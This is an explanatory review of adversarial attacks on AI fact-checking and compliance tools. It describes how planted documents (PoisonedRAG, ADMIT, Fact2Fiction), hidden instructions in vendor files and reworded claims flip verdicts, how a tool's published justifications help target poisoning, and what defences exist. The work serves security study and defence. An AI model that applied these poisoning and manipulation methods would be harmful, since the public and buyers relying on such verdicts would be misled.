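# Adversarial manipulation of AI fact-checking and compliance tools: poisoned sources, jailbreaks and defences

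## How does an AI verification tool reach its verdict, and where can an outsider interfere?

An AI verification tool checks whether a claim is true (automated fact-checking) or whether a document meets a set of rules (compliance analysis). Its verdict is a label: "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence" for a claim, and "compliant" or "flagged" for a document. Most current tools use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and many add a written explanation.

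Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) report in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, that developers turned to automation because human checkers could no longer keep up with the volume of claims online. The people a verdict affects may want a particular result, such as a campaign that doesn't want its rumour marked false or a supplier that wants its part approved. They often write some of the text that the tool reads, so they can try to influence the verdict without breaking into any computer.

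### A fact-checker, a compliance tool and their users

The social network X attaches Community Notes, which are short corrections with sources, to misleading posts once enough users with differing views rate a note helpful. It now also lets outside developers connect AI systems that write notes. Li and Bakker (2026) ran one such system from November 2025 to January 2026 and describe it in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. For posts that users had flagged, the system searched the web and X, assessed whether there was enough evidence for a note, drafted one, ran quality filters over the draft and submitted it. It produced 1,614 notes, and human raters decided which of them the public saw.

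*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) simulates a purchasing department. A buyer issues a request for quotation, vendors send in their documents, and a language model extracts the compliance data from each submission into a fixed format for other software. If the buyer's rule required a part that withstands 90 degrees, a full compliance tool would find the temperature rating in the vendor's data sheet, compare it with the rule, and mark the part compliant or flag it.

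Users sent the chatbots Grok and Perplexity 1,555,275 English-language requests for a fact-check between February and September 2025, according to a count cited in *Fact-check?* (2026). The *AI Community Notes tracker* from Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, links to a report that eight AI bots now write half of X's Community Notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) describes a smaller operation, in which a bot drafts notes on US election rumours and its builder approves each one before submission. Professional fact-checkers mostly want help finding claims. More than 25 Arab organisations used AI tools from the British charity Full Fact for this purpose until Google cut the funding in 2025 and they lost access, according to Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026).

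The record on compliance tools is mostly research. Watson and colleagues list studies in which language models check supplier offers for formal errors, read chemical safety sheets and extract data from customs documents. Nearly all products sold in the European Union will soon need a machine-readable record called a digital product passport, which Watson and colleagues expect to add to demand for such tools.

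### One claim, step by step

Liu and colleagues divide fact-checking into four stages: claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) break down the middle stages further, using the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France.

**Selection.** No tool can check everything, so a selection step picks out claims that are specific enough to check and could do harm if false. The Acme claim is specific enough because it names a company and a country. On X, users do much of the selection by flagging posts. A false statement may never be checked if it is vague enough.

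Some tools search with the claim as it stands. Others split it into questions, such as who founded Acme, where that person was born, and which country that place is in. Each question depends on the previous answer, so one version of the tool makes the model supply a quotation with each answer and checks it against the source before using the answer in the next search. In a test on 293 claims with small stores of evidence, the more elaborate procedures used two to nine times as many model calls as a single search, without a consistent gain in accuracy. The extra steps also give an attacker more places to interfere. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a badly split claim can spoil the verdict of an otherwise capable model.

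**Retrieval.** The tool now fetches passages to reason over. When a language model answers from passages fetched for the question, the design is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model sees only the k passages that match best, the "top-k". In the system of Pavlíček and colleagues, each search returns up to 40 candidates, of which at most eight go into the packet for the model. The Acme claim needs three passages, which state that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France.

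**Weighing and verdict.** The language model, now acting as judge, reads the claim and the packet. It records whether each passage supports or contradicts the claim, and with what confidence, then gives a verdict. Ordinary program code accepts a "supported" or "refuted" verdict only if the judge rated at least one passage as pointing the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise, it changes the verdict to "not enough information". The judge can also abstain by choosing that label itself.

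**Justification.** Finally, the tool explains its verdict in prose, but the explanation may not match the label. For a claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions, Pavlíček and colleagues' tool retrieved the right sentence. In its written reasoning, the judge correctly concluded that the claim was refuted, but its verdict field read "supported". The checking code found no supporting passage and changed the answer to "not enough information". The final result was therefore wrong even though the evidence was complete and no attacker was involved.

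*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) formally defines the core of the procedure. Given a claim *c* and a collection of documents *D*, the tool retrieves the *K* most relevant documents, *Ê* ⊆ *D*, and predicts a label *y* from *c* and *Ê*. An outsider who can alter the claim, add to the collection or influence which documents the tool retrieves can therefore change the label without modifying the model.

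### Why a similar passage is not a reliable one

Retrieval ranks passages by how closely they resemble the query. The older method uses a formula called BM25, which scores a passage by the query terms it contains and adjusts for the passage's length. The newer method, dense retrieval, uses a trained model to turn each text into a list of numbers (768 in the system of Pavlíček and colleagues), so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The program treats each list as an arrow and compares the claim with a passage using the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge.

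Many tools merge the two rankings. Pavlíček and colleagues give each passage *d* the score

score(*d*) = Σ 1 / (60 + *r*(*d*)),

where *r*(*d*) is its rank in each list, counting from zero, and the sum runs over the lists in which it appears. A passage that comes second in both lists scores 1/61 + 1/61, or about 0.0328. That beats a passage that comes first in one and tenth in the other, at 1/60 + 1/69, or about 0.0312. A further model can then compare the claim with each candidate and reorder them.

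None of this arithmetic accounts for who wrote a passage or whether it is true. In the Acme example, the passage about Alder is true and necessary, but the only content word it shares with the claim is "France". A false page stating that Acme's founder was born in Spain would share nearly all of the claim's content words and would probably rank higher.

In 2026 Full Fact asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims it was checking, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. One Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, but then added false statements about King Charles and cited fake news articles as evidence. The articles were about the relevant people, and Full Fact did not claim that anyone had put them there for chatbots to find.

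The judge may not be able to tell that a passage is untrustworthy just by reading it, because a false text need not look false. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) cites research in which human experts detected deception no better than chance, and other work in which AI-written text imitated the style of truthful writing. Some tools still ask the model to assess the credibility of each piece of evidence, as the prompt for the final step does in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025). To assess a source, though, the tool needs information from outside the passage.

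### Four kinds of attack

Schlichtkrull classifies attacks on AI systems by whether the attacker addresses the system directly or leaves text for it to find, and by whether the text contains instructions or information.

| | Direct: the attacker writes the user's input | Indirect: the tool comes across the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** | Jailbreak by command: a user tells the model to drop its rules | Embedded instruction: a document contains a command to the AI that reads it |
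| **Data** | Persuasive wording: a user frames or argues a case until the model gives way | Source poisoning: false or slanted material sits where the tool will retrieve it as evidence |

A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to break the rules its developer or operator set. Jailbreaks fall in both cells of the left-hand column because a user can get a model to break its rules with an order or with a persuasive story or argument. Persuasive wording also includes a milder case, a claim worded to make the tool misjudge it. An embedded instruction, which the security literature calls indirect prompt injection, works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the untrusted document as one stretch of text. Wei and colleagues attribute this class of weakness to that shared context.

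Source poisoning is what Schlichtkrull calls "attacks by content", and a planted document is a single piece of poisoned material. To distinguish these attacks from embedded instructions, Schlichtkrull imagines two ticket sellers. The first uses its page to tell the AI to ignore cheaper competitors. The second falsely promises a large refund. A filter that looks for commands may catch the first page but not the second, which is dangerous only because its promise is false. Detecting that requires evidence from other sources.

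Real attacks do not always fit a single category. Watson and colleagues tested hidden text that instructed the model to replace a correct figure with a wrong one. This is an instruction, but it resembles the corrections that honest users routinely make.

### What the attacker wants, knows and controls

An attacker's most obvious aim is to get a false item cleared, such as a fabricated claim marked as supported or a part below specification marked as compliant. The reverse aim is to discredit a true item, such as a competitor's product or an accurate news report. The difficulty of discrediting a true item depends on how the tool handles unclear evidence. AVeriTeC, a widely used test set of real claims, has separate labels for missing evidence and for conflicting evidence. The prompt in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* tells the model to mark a claim "not supported" whenever the evidence is mixed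 or inconclusive, so an attacker can get a true claim rejected by making the evidence unclear, without proving the claim false.

An attacker may also want the tool to stop working. Wei and colleagues describe "jamming" documents, which make good evidence harder to retrieve or use. The payloads that Watson and colleagues tried included one that made the model abandon the required output format, which could leave the buyer's software with a record it cannot read. Another was meant to extract confidential information, which has little to do with the verdict.

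Security researchers distinguish black-box access, where the attacker sees only the tool's outputs, from white-box access, where the attacker can inspect the model itself. Most attacks on claims in Liu and colleagues' survey assume black-box access, but outputs can reveal a lot. One method in the survey uses the justification the tool writes for its readers as a guide for fabricating counter-evidence. Some operators publish far more than outputs. Li and Bakker released their prompts and code, and X did the same for its own note writer, according to the summary by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes*. Publishing this material helps outsiders find faults in these systems, but also lets an attacker test attacks on a copy.

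An attacker's control matters at least as much as their knowledge. Some attackers can only choose the wording of the claim. Others can publish web pages that may reach the top-k search results, and filling one of eight places is very different from filling all eight. Schlichtkrull notes that attacks also vary in breadth, from pages meant for any AI that reads them to pages made for a single system.

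### Counting a successful attack

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the attacker's intended result. The intended result differs from study to study, and percentages with different definitions should not be ranked together. Watson and colleagues built telltale text into their attacks and had a program search the model's output for it, over 3,000 trials. Schlichtkrull instead reports a "vulnerability rate", the share of misleading documents that a model passes on to its user.

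AI fact-checkers also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. Of the several systems *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists on AVeriTeC's development claims, the best reached 75.2% accuracy. A wrong verdict after an attack may therefore have nothing to do with the attack, so a careful study counts only claims that the tool had judged correctly beforehand, or runs a comparison without the attack. Even the correct answer can be uncertain. *Fact-check?* reports that Grok-3's verdicts agreed with a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time across 188 posts, while the professionals agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

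Liu and colleagues also require that an altered claim still read fluently and deserve its original label. Otherwise, a "success" may show only that the tool cannot read garbled text. A good score on an ordinary benchmark is also weak evidence that a tool can resist attacks, because the standard test sets supply clean and complete evidence, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) observes.

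### Who writes the evidence

A fact-checker and a compliance tool can run on the same model and retrieval code but face very different risks, because different people write the text they retrieve. When Pavlíček and colleagues tested their system at full scale, it searched about twenty million Wikipedia passages. Against a tool like this, an attacker's text must compete with a great deal of writing by people who have no stake in the claim, and the tool can look for a second source that contradicts the first. This protection is weaker for breaking news, when few sources exist yet, and websites that copy one another do not count as independent.

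A compliance tool often has only the supplier's file as evidence. The supplier wrote that file, chose what to leave out and stands to gain from the result. Searching the file again only returns more of the supplier's own statements. Watson and colleagues recommend cross-referencing several sources of truth. To do that, the buyer would have to get a record from someone else, such as a test report sent directly by the laboratory.

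## How do planted documents flip a fact-checker's verdict?

A planted document has no effect until the tool retrieves it, and the tool may also retrieve genuine evidence that contradicts it. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on fact-checkers designed for these conditions. The planted document has to rank in the top-k results, outweigh the genuine passages retrieved with it, and lead the model to write a believable justification. The justification matters because a flipped label with a muddled explanation may alert a human reviewer.

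In the Acme example, the model would read the true passages about Mira and Alder alongside the false page that gives the founder's birthplace as Spain, and would have to choose between them. If it accepted the false page, it would cite it in its explanation. A reader who didn't follow the link would see an ordinary answer with a source.

### Early experiments with false evidence

In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (2022), Du, Bosselut and Manning used Grover, a language model trained on news, to write ten fake articles about each claim they targeted. They added the articles to the evidence store of FEVER, a benchmark of about 185,000 claims that tools check against the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. They then tested three leading fact-checkers on claims that were either false or impossible to verify. Accuracy fell from 73% to 29% for CorefBERT,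 from 71% to 29% for KGAT and from 76% to 52% for MLA. With only one fake sentence in the evidence, accuracy still fell to about 35% for CorefBERT and KGAT.

Fake sentences could lower accuracy just by pushing useful ones out of the small set the model reads. To test this, Du and colleagues put random Wikipedia sentences in the same places. Performance dropped by about 7%, compared with about 30% for the fake sentences. Most of the changed verdicts also moved to "supported", the verdict the fake articles argued for.

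Claims with no evidence either way were the easiest to attack. MLA's accuracy on false claims fell only from 79% to 72%, because Wikipedia still supplied sentences that refuted them. On claims where the right answer was "not enough evidence", its accuracy fell from 73% to 32%. Researchers call such a gap in the available information a "data void", and a planted document that fills one faces no competing evidence.

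Text written for a particular claim did far more harm than a large volume of ordinary web pages on the same subject. Du and colleagues collected 74 million online news documents that shared keywords with the claims, and nearly every claim matched at least one. KGAT's accuracy fell only from 71% to 67%, because the retrieval step rarely chose sentences from these articles as evidence. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, since Grover worked from the exact wording of each claim and copied it outright in about a fifth of cases. Also, few people argue online about typical FEVER claims, and a contentious claim would attract more opposing articles.

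Crowdworkers who looked at the evidence for 1,000 claims spotted only 24% of the fake, machine-written sentences. About half of the sentences they marked as machine-written were genuine.

Du and colleagues also altered documents already in the store. When they added a reworded version of the claim to a relevant Wikipedia article, accuracy fell to 33% for CorefBERT, 37% for KGAT and 53% for MLA. Human editors have made similar changes by hand. Du and colleagues cite an assessment that the Croatian edition of Wikipedia had a nationalist slant for at least ten years.

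*Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2023) distinguishes between planting false evidence and hiding true evidence. One example uses the false claim that Yoo Jae Suk hosts the television show *Weekly Idol*. Wikipedia names the real hosts. An attacker can hide this evidence by rewriting the sentence to say only that a comedian and a rapper host the show. The sentence is still true but no longer refutes the claim, so the verdict changes from "refuted" to "not enough evidence". Swapping some letters for lookalikes can have the same effect, because the software processes them as different characters even though a human sees no difference. To plant evidence, the attacker writes a sentence that names Yoo Jae Suk as a host, and the verdict changes to "supported".

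Hiding evidence works on true claims as well as false ones, and the attacker may never have to publish a lie. But the attacker must be able to replace the original text, and few outsiders can edit a newspaper's archive or a government website. Planting evidence only requires adding text. Abdelnabi and Fritz found that a planted sentence could still sway the model when the original evidence remained in the store. Later researchers have concentrated on planting.

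PoisonedRAG, which Zou, Geng and colleagues first published in 2024, adapted the method to large language models. It has a language model write false passages, tests whether they can mislead a model on their own, and attaches the user's question to each one so that the retrieval step ranks it highly. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FACT2FICTION*, credit it with showing that a small number of such passages can mislead a system with a very large document store. But it targeted simple question-answering systems that searched only once before answering. Wu and colleagues add that earlier attacks generally assumed that planted text would fill all the top-k search results, which would leave no other retrieved text to outweigh.

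### Rehearsing against honest evidence

ADMIT, which Wu and colleagues released in October 2025, drops that assumption. The attacker may add one to five short documents per claim, which must be readable prose without commands to the AI. The attacker can't see the target's model, search method or list of preferred sources.

The attacker tests false documents on a language model that stands in for the real fact-checker. A web search on the claim supplies honest passages like those a fact-checker would find. Another model drafts a false document, and the stand-in judges the claim with the draft placed among the honest passages. If the verdict doesn't flip, the drafting model uses the stand-in's reasons to try again. The finished document opens with phrases that someone checking the claim might search for, which helps it rank in search results.

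Wu and colleagues use the false claim that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands to show how the drafts change. A flat denial failed, as did several invented legal and historical arguments. The draft that worked conceded that Amsterdam is the constitutional capital, but stressed that the government sits in The Hague and called that city the capital in practice. The honest evidence already mentioned The Hague's role, and a false document that exaggerates something true gives the model less to reject.

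In rehearsal, the first document fooled the stand-in for 41 of 100 FEVER claims, and within five attempts that number rose to 65. The average cost was 1.3 US cents per claim. Documents written by the open model Qwen2.5-32B were about as effective as GPT-4o's, so attackers would not need a commercial service that could ban them.

The planted documents were usually retrieved. Wu and colleagues tested four retrieval methods. BM25, which counts matching words, ranked every planted document in the top five. The dense methods, except an older one called Contriever, found more than 90% on average once the documents included the extra search phrases. Contriever found only about half on HealthVer, a set of medical claims that often contain typos and informal wording.

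ADMIT differs most visibly from its predecessor, PoisonedRAG, in the justification. GPT-4o had refuted the claim that dogs or cats can spread COVID-19 to humans. A PoisonedRAG document reported vaguely that animal studies suggested pets might do so, and GPT-4o kept its verdict on the grounds that no evidence showed pets playing a substantial role. The ADMIT document instead cited an invented joint statement by two health authorities, with a date and a number of cases. GPT-4o changed its verdict to "supported" and gave the joint statement, including its date, as the reason.

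Wu and colleagues report that every successful attack came with a deceptive justification of this kind, but their own examples contradict this. In one, the true claim was that only Florida borders both the Atlantic and the Gulf of Mexico, and the planted document invented a waterway in Alabama. o1-mini answered "refuted", followed by an explanation that only Florida borders both and that nothing supported the story about Alabama. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that on some clear-cut claims, models gave the attacker's verdict with explanations that cast doubt on the evidence. Software that read only the verdict would miss all of these cases, some of which a reviewer would catch by reading the explanations.

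### What the 86% and the 0.93 in a million measure

*ADMIT* reports an average attack success rate of 86% at a "poisoning rate" of 0.93 in a million, where the rate is the number of documents planted for one claim divided by the number of passages in the store. That rate applies to only two of the four datasets, FEVER and Climate-FEVER (a set of claims about the climate), which share a store of 5,416,568 passages. Five planted documents would be about 0.92 in a million of that store, close to the published figure. The other two stores are much smaller. Five documents make up about one in 1,400 of HealthVer's 6,961 passages and nearly one in 1,000 of the 5,183 in SciFact, a set of scientific claims.

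If a fact-checking tool retrieves five passages from its document store and an attacker has planted five that rank well, the model may read only planted text. The size of the store then hardly matters, because the five million honest passages in it never reach the model. Each planted document targets a single claim, so flipping 100 different claims would take 500 documents.

The 86% appears to come from this most favourable setting, in which the attacker plants five documents and the tool retrieves five passages. For that setting Wu and colleagues report success rates of 90% on open models, 86% on reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and 84% on commercial models. When the tool retrieved ten passages, so that about five honest ones stayed in, the rates were 80%, 67% and 65%. With a single planted document they were lower again. The results for GPT-4o show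 how much depends on the mixture:

| What GPT-4o reads | FEVER | Climate-FEVER | HealthVer | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five passages, nearly all planted | 81% | 81% | 78% | 95% |
| Ten passages, about five planted | 63% | 67% | 59% | 82% |
| Ten passages, one planted | 44% | 40% | 21% | 48% |
| Five passages, one planted | 43% | 38% | 23% | 44% |

The last two rows are almost the same. Raising the number of unplanted passages from four to nine gave GPT-4o no clear protection against one false document. Du and colleagues found the same in much older systems. One fake sentence in the evidence cut accuracy on false claims by 23.9% when the system read five sentences and by 23.7% when it read ten. This may be because only one or two of the unplanted passages address the claim directly, and the lower-ranked ones add little. Reading more passages helps mainly when it adds unplanted evidence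 to a set that would otherwise be filled with planted documents.

ADMIT succeeded 21% to 48% of the time with one document of about 50 words, which is still high for a tool that publishes verdicts. Its predecessor, PoisonedRAG, succeeded 19% to 37% of the time under the same conditions. ADMIT did better on FEVER (44% against 19%) but slightly worse on HealthVer (21% against 22%), so rehearsal did not help with every kind of claim.

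The attack's success depended heavily on how much the model already knew. Wu and colleagues sorted claims by comparing the model's answer from memory, its answer with honest evidence and the true answer. The attack succeeded 52% of the time when all three agreed, 75% when memory and evidence conflicted, and 98% when neither memory nor the store offered an answer. Du and colleagues' finding about data voids therefore still held for far more capable models.

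Two counting rules affect these percentages in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues counted only full reversals between "supported" and "refuted". On FEVER, with five planted documents, another 10% of claims ended as "not enough information", which would also suit an attacker who only wanted to stop a false claim from being labelled false. The researchers also measured flips from the tool's verdict without an attack, even if that verdict was wrong, so some "successes" may have corrected an error.

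### Why splitting a claim gets in the attacker's way

All of these attacks target the claim as a whole, but many recent fact-checkers break the claim into questions before they search. *FACT2FICTION* (He and colleagues, August 2025) attacks two such tools, InFact and DEFAME. InFact, which won a 2024 competition on the AVeriTeC test set, first lists questions about the claim, then searches for an answer to each. DEFAME plans each round of searches based on what the last round found.

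Their example is the claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A PoisonedRAG document might report that Connery's close friends confirmed he sent Steve Jobs such a letter. A tool that searched for the claim itself would probably retrieve this document and might accept it as true. InFact or DEFAME might also generate a question about what kind of source first published the story. The friends' confirmation doesn't answer that question, so it would probably rank low and would be of little use to the model even if retrieved. The search would instead lead to Scoopertino, a satirical website that invents news about Apple. That answer can show that the claim is a joke even if planted documents have corrupted some of the others.

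He and colleagues built a simple tool that searched once with the whole claim. At the highest rate of planting in their main comparison, PoisonedRAG flipped 57% of that tool's verdicts, compared with 42% for DEFAME and 45% for InFact, which both split the claim. Splitting helped, but PoisonedRAG still often succeeded, even though it was not designed to counter splitting.

Fact2Fiction, the attack that He and colleagues designed, splits the claim into parts as the fact-checker would. One language model, the "planner", writes its own questions and chooses a false answer to each, keeping the answers consistent. It also tries to predict what the tool will search for. Another model, the "executor", turns the false answers into short documents. In the Connery case, one of these documents would give a false account of where the story first appeared and compete with the satirical website as evidence.

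He and colleagues tested the attack on real claims from AVeriTeC, keeping for each tool only the claims it had judged correctly before the attack: 269 for DEFAME, 274 for InFact and 265 for the simple tool. Each claim had its own store of material from Google searches, averaging 823 items, so a planting rate of 1% means about eight documents per claim and 8% means about 66. These numbers of documents are not far from ADMIT's, but the rates are much higher than its 0.93 in a million because the stores are thousands of times smaller.

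| Tool | Planted documents per claim | PoisonedRAG | Fact2Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | about 8 | 33.5% | 42.4% |
| DEFAME | about 66 | 42.4% | 63.6% |
| InFact | about 8 | 35.8% | 46.0% |
| InFact | about 66 | 45.3% | 59.9% |
| Simple tool | about 8 | 42.4% | 43.4% |
| Simple tool | about 66 | 57.4% | 65.7% |

The gain over PoisonedRAG that He and colleagues report, 8.9 to 21.2 percentage points, is for DEFAME and InFact. On the simple tool with eight documents, the gain was one point, as one would expect if the new attack's strength comes from matching how a tool splits a claim.

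Fact2Fiction also needed far fewer documents than PoisonedRAG. It planted about 16 per claim against DEFAME or eight against InFact, while PoisonedRAG had to plant about 130, a rate of 16%, to do as well. Eight pages that suddenly appear about one claim are harder to notice than 130.

Retrieval explains only part of Fact2Fiction's advantage over PoisonedRAG. With eight planted documents per claim, about a quarter of the evidence InFact retrieved was false under either attack (25.4% for Fact2Fiction and 24.7% for PoisonedRAG), but Fact2Fiction flipped 46.0% of the verdicts and PoisonedRAG 35.8%. The outcome also depended on which questions the false evidence answered.

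The absolute figures are somewhat uncertain. He and colleagues ran the models at a setting that lets answers vary between runs, and their results don't include a second run without an attack, so some verdicts may have changed by chance. Their tables also list two success rates for PoisonedRAG against DEFAME with about eight documents, 33.5% and 25.2%, for what seems to be the same set-up. Fact2Fiction's success rate is higher than either figure.

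### What a published explanation gives away

Before planting any documents, the Fact2Fiction attacker submits the claim to the tool and reads the justification. This is realistic for services such as Grok on X, which will explain a verdict to anyone who asks. The justification shows which piece of evidence decided the verdict, and the attacker can use that to choose what to write and where to concentrate effort.

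He and colleagues show how an attacker might choose what to plant, using the claim that a new food law in New Zealand bans gardening. The tool refuted the claim, explaining that the law put minor limits on community gardens but affirmed people's right to grow and trade food. An attacker who hadn't read this explanation might plant a general statement that the law restricts gardening, which the tool had already found evidence against. One who had read it could invent strict registration rules for sharing and trading food, to undercut the point the verdict relied on.

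The planner also uses the explanation to score how important each question is, and it gives the important ones more of the planted documents. Whether the law mentions a ban on gardening is decisive, so that question gets more documents than one about the public's reaction to the law.

To measure the value of each use of the justification, He and colleagues removed them one at a time. With eight documents per claim against InFact, spreading the documents evenly over the questions lowered the success rate from 46.0% to 33.6%. This 12.4-point drop is the source of the reported gain of "up to 12.4%". The lower rate is slightly below PoisonedRAG's 35.8%, so at this scale the attack's whole advantage over PoisonedRAG came from how it divided the documents among the questions. With 66 documents, the same change lowered the success rate by only three points, because the attacker had enough documents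 to cover every question. Ignoring the justification when writing the false answers lowered the rate by 2.6 points with eight documents and 6.6 with 66.

He and colleagues call this a trade-off between transparency and security. A tool that published only its label would give an attacker less information. Their experiment doesn't show exactly how much less, because every version of the attack used the justification to some extent. ADMIT gets its feedback from the stand-in instead of the target's justifications, and it still succeeded 63% of the time against GPT-4o on FEVER with honest evidence in half the places. An attacker can therefore partly make up for missing justifications by practising on a stand-in.

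Withholding explanations would also hurt honest users. Abdelnabi and Fritz point out that users need to inspect the evidence behind a verdict, and that manipulated evidence can deceive them too. In the Florida case above, the explanation was the only sign that the label was wrong. Withholding explanations from everyone would protect the tool against attackers who can plant only a few documents, but it would also make successful attacks harder to detect. On these numbers, the case for withholding looks weak, except perhaps for a tool that judges the same claim repeatedly and lets anyone query it in advance. If a tool judges a claim only once and explains the verdict afterwards, an attacker can't use the explanation to change that verdict.

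### From a fixed store to the live web

Every experiment described here assumes that the attacker can get documents into the collection the fact-checker searches. Du and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and He and colleagues each wrote their false documents directly into a fixed collection. On the live web, an attacker would have to publish the page and get a search engine to index it and rank it for the right query. He and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that AVeriTeC's evidence comes from 397,491 sources, including platforms where anyone can post. This shows that an attacker could post a false page on some of these sources, but not how often the page would reach the fact-checker. For ethical reasons, Wu and colleagues tested only on academic benchmarks, not live platforms.

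A fixed store also removes clues that a real tool could use. An ADMIT document that reports a statement by the World Health Organization is bare text, with no sign that it came from an unknown website. Wu and colleagues list this as a limitation, since working fact-checkers also look at the publisher and the date. The defences that both teams tried, mostly filters on the text itself, reduced the success rates in some cases but did not stop the attacks.

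The results also depend on the choice of claims, and neither study's sample resembles a day's rumours. Wu and colleagues took 100 claims from each dataset, half of them supported and half refuted by the tool. He and colleagues kept only claims that each tool had correctly judged true or false. Many FEVER claims are small alterations of Wikipedia sentences. Models already contain a lot of information about such claims, which were the hardest to flip. A rumour about an event from the same morning would be closer to the claims on which ADMIT succeeded 98% of the time. Under live conditions, documents could therefore be harder to plant but more persuasive once in place.

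The attackers also knew the claim's exact wording, but this helped them only modestly. When He and colleagues had the tools check a reworded version of each claim, Fact2Fiction's success with eight documents fell from 42.4% to 39.4% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 39.4% on InFact. A single planted document can also affect claims other than its target. Wu and colleagues found no such spillover on three of their datasets when the documents carried precise search phrases. When they used broad keywords such as "COVID-19", documents written for other claims influenced 26% of the HealthVer claims they tested. For that test, they had planted 500 documents in a store of 6,961 passages, far above the headline rate.

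Both 2025 studies tested models from early 2025 or before, including GPT-4o, o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so their results don't carry over directly to the models fact-checkers can use in 2026. Results already differed widely between models of the same period. When He and colleagues ran DEFAME on Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o-mini, Fact2Fiction's success rate with about eight documents fell from 42% to 24% and 26% respectively, and its lead over PoisonedRAG shrank to between three and four points. With about 66 documents, it still flipped 46% and 47% of verdicts. In ADMIT, reasoning models did about as badly as commercial ones when half the evidence was genuine, so longer reasoning offered no obvious protection.

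Better models help attackers as well. He and colleagues kept DEFAME running on GPT-4o-mini but used DeepSeek-V3 to plan the attack and write the documents. The attack's success rate rose from 42% to 51% with about eight documents, and from 64% to 71% with 66.

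## Can the person who submits a claim mislead the tool by wording alone?

A fact-checking tool has to read the claim it checks, so whoever writes the claim can try to mislead the tool through wording alone, without planting any documents. The writer can do this even when someone else requests the check. On X, a user typically replies to another person's post with a stock question such as "is this true?", and Grok then judges the post. *Fact-check?* collected 47,899 requests of this kind from January and February 2026.

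Rewording makes a claim harder to check but, unlike a jailbreak, leaves the tool's rules alone.

### From misspellings to puzzles

Liu and colleagues reviewed 38 attacks on claims, 22 of which change individual characters or words. Current tools withstand most such changes. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of altered spelling on three fact-checkers that search the web, and no kind succeeded on more than about 12% of claims. When digits replaced letters, one of the tools, HiSS, often refused to give a verdict.

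Ou and colleagues' own attack rewrites the sentence without changing how words are spelled. Some rewrites disrupt the search by using rare synonyms, describing a person instead of naming them, adding true but irrelevant background, or scattering the keywords over several clauses. The tool then writes worse search queries and retrieves less relevant pages. Other rewrites disrupt the reasoning that follows, using double negatives, nested clauses, conditional phrasing or unrelated facts.

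A third class turns a simple claim into a chain of inferences. Suppose the original claim is that Acme's founder, Mira, was born in Alder. The attacker could write instead that Acme's founder was born in the city with the Museum of Clocks. If Mira is the only founder and Alder has the only such museum, the claim hasn't changed. But the tool must now work out who founded Acme and where the museum is before it can check the birthplace, and a mistake at either step can lead to a wrong verdict.

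The attacker sees only a tool's inputs and outputs, and practises on a stand-in, a version of GPT-4o with web search. GPT-4o rewrites the claim and the stand-in checks it. If the verdict is still correct, a planning step selects either a refinement of the same trick or a different one, for up to ten rounds. Ou and colleagues ran this on 1,642 real-world claims, about half of them true, from a test set called MOCHEG, and then gave the rewritten claims to the three target tools.

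| Tool | Accuracy, original claims | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Best rate from altered spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 19.5% | 8.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 18.8% | 12.1% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 31.4% | 8.9% |

DEFAME's accuracy fell the most of the three tools, from 78.7% to 53.7%, and this is the fall Ou and colleagues report in their abstract. Guessing would be right about half the time on this set, so LEMMA and DEFAME ended up little better than chance. DEFAME had resisted PoisonedRAG's planted documents better than a simple tool did, but its more elaborate searches gave it no visible advantage here.

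The stand-in's accuracy fell even further, from 90.5% to 57.4%. It started high partly because the stand-in often found a published fact-check of the same claim it was judging. Rewording the claim may have lowered accuracy in part by making that fact-check harder to find. A new rumour has no published fact-check, so these figures may not predict how much rewording one would mislead the tool.

### Does the reworded claim still mean the same thing?

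A wrong verdict counts as a successful attack only if the reworded sentence makes the same claim as the original. While refining a claim, Ou and colleagues required one model to score the two sentences as at least 0.85 similar and another to classify each as implying the other. A language model also checked that the tool's justification was still about the claim.

For the final count, the researchers lowered the required similarity score to 0.7 and required only that the two sentences not contradict each other. People then reviewed the cases that passed only this looser test to confirm that they kept the factual intent. Reviewers also judged whether the claims were readable.

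The looser test can accept vaguer claims. If Mira was born in France, "Mira was born in Spain" is false and "Mira was born in Europe" is true, yet the two sentences don't contradict each other. A tool that marked the second one "supported" would be right, but the attack would count as a success unless a reviewer intervened.

Relaxing the test can only add successes, so it probably inflates the result. We can't tell by how much, because Ou and colleagues give no results for the strict test alone and don't say how many successes depended on human review. They defend the change by arguing that misleading these tools often requires subtle shifts in meaning. But if a claim's meaning has shifted, even slightly, the tool may be right to give a different answer.

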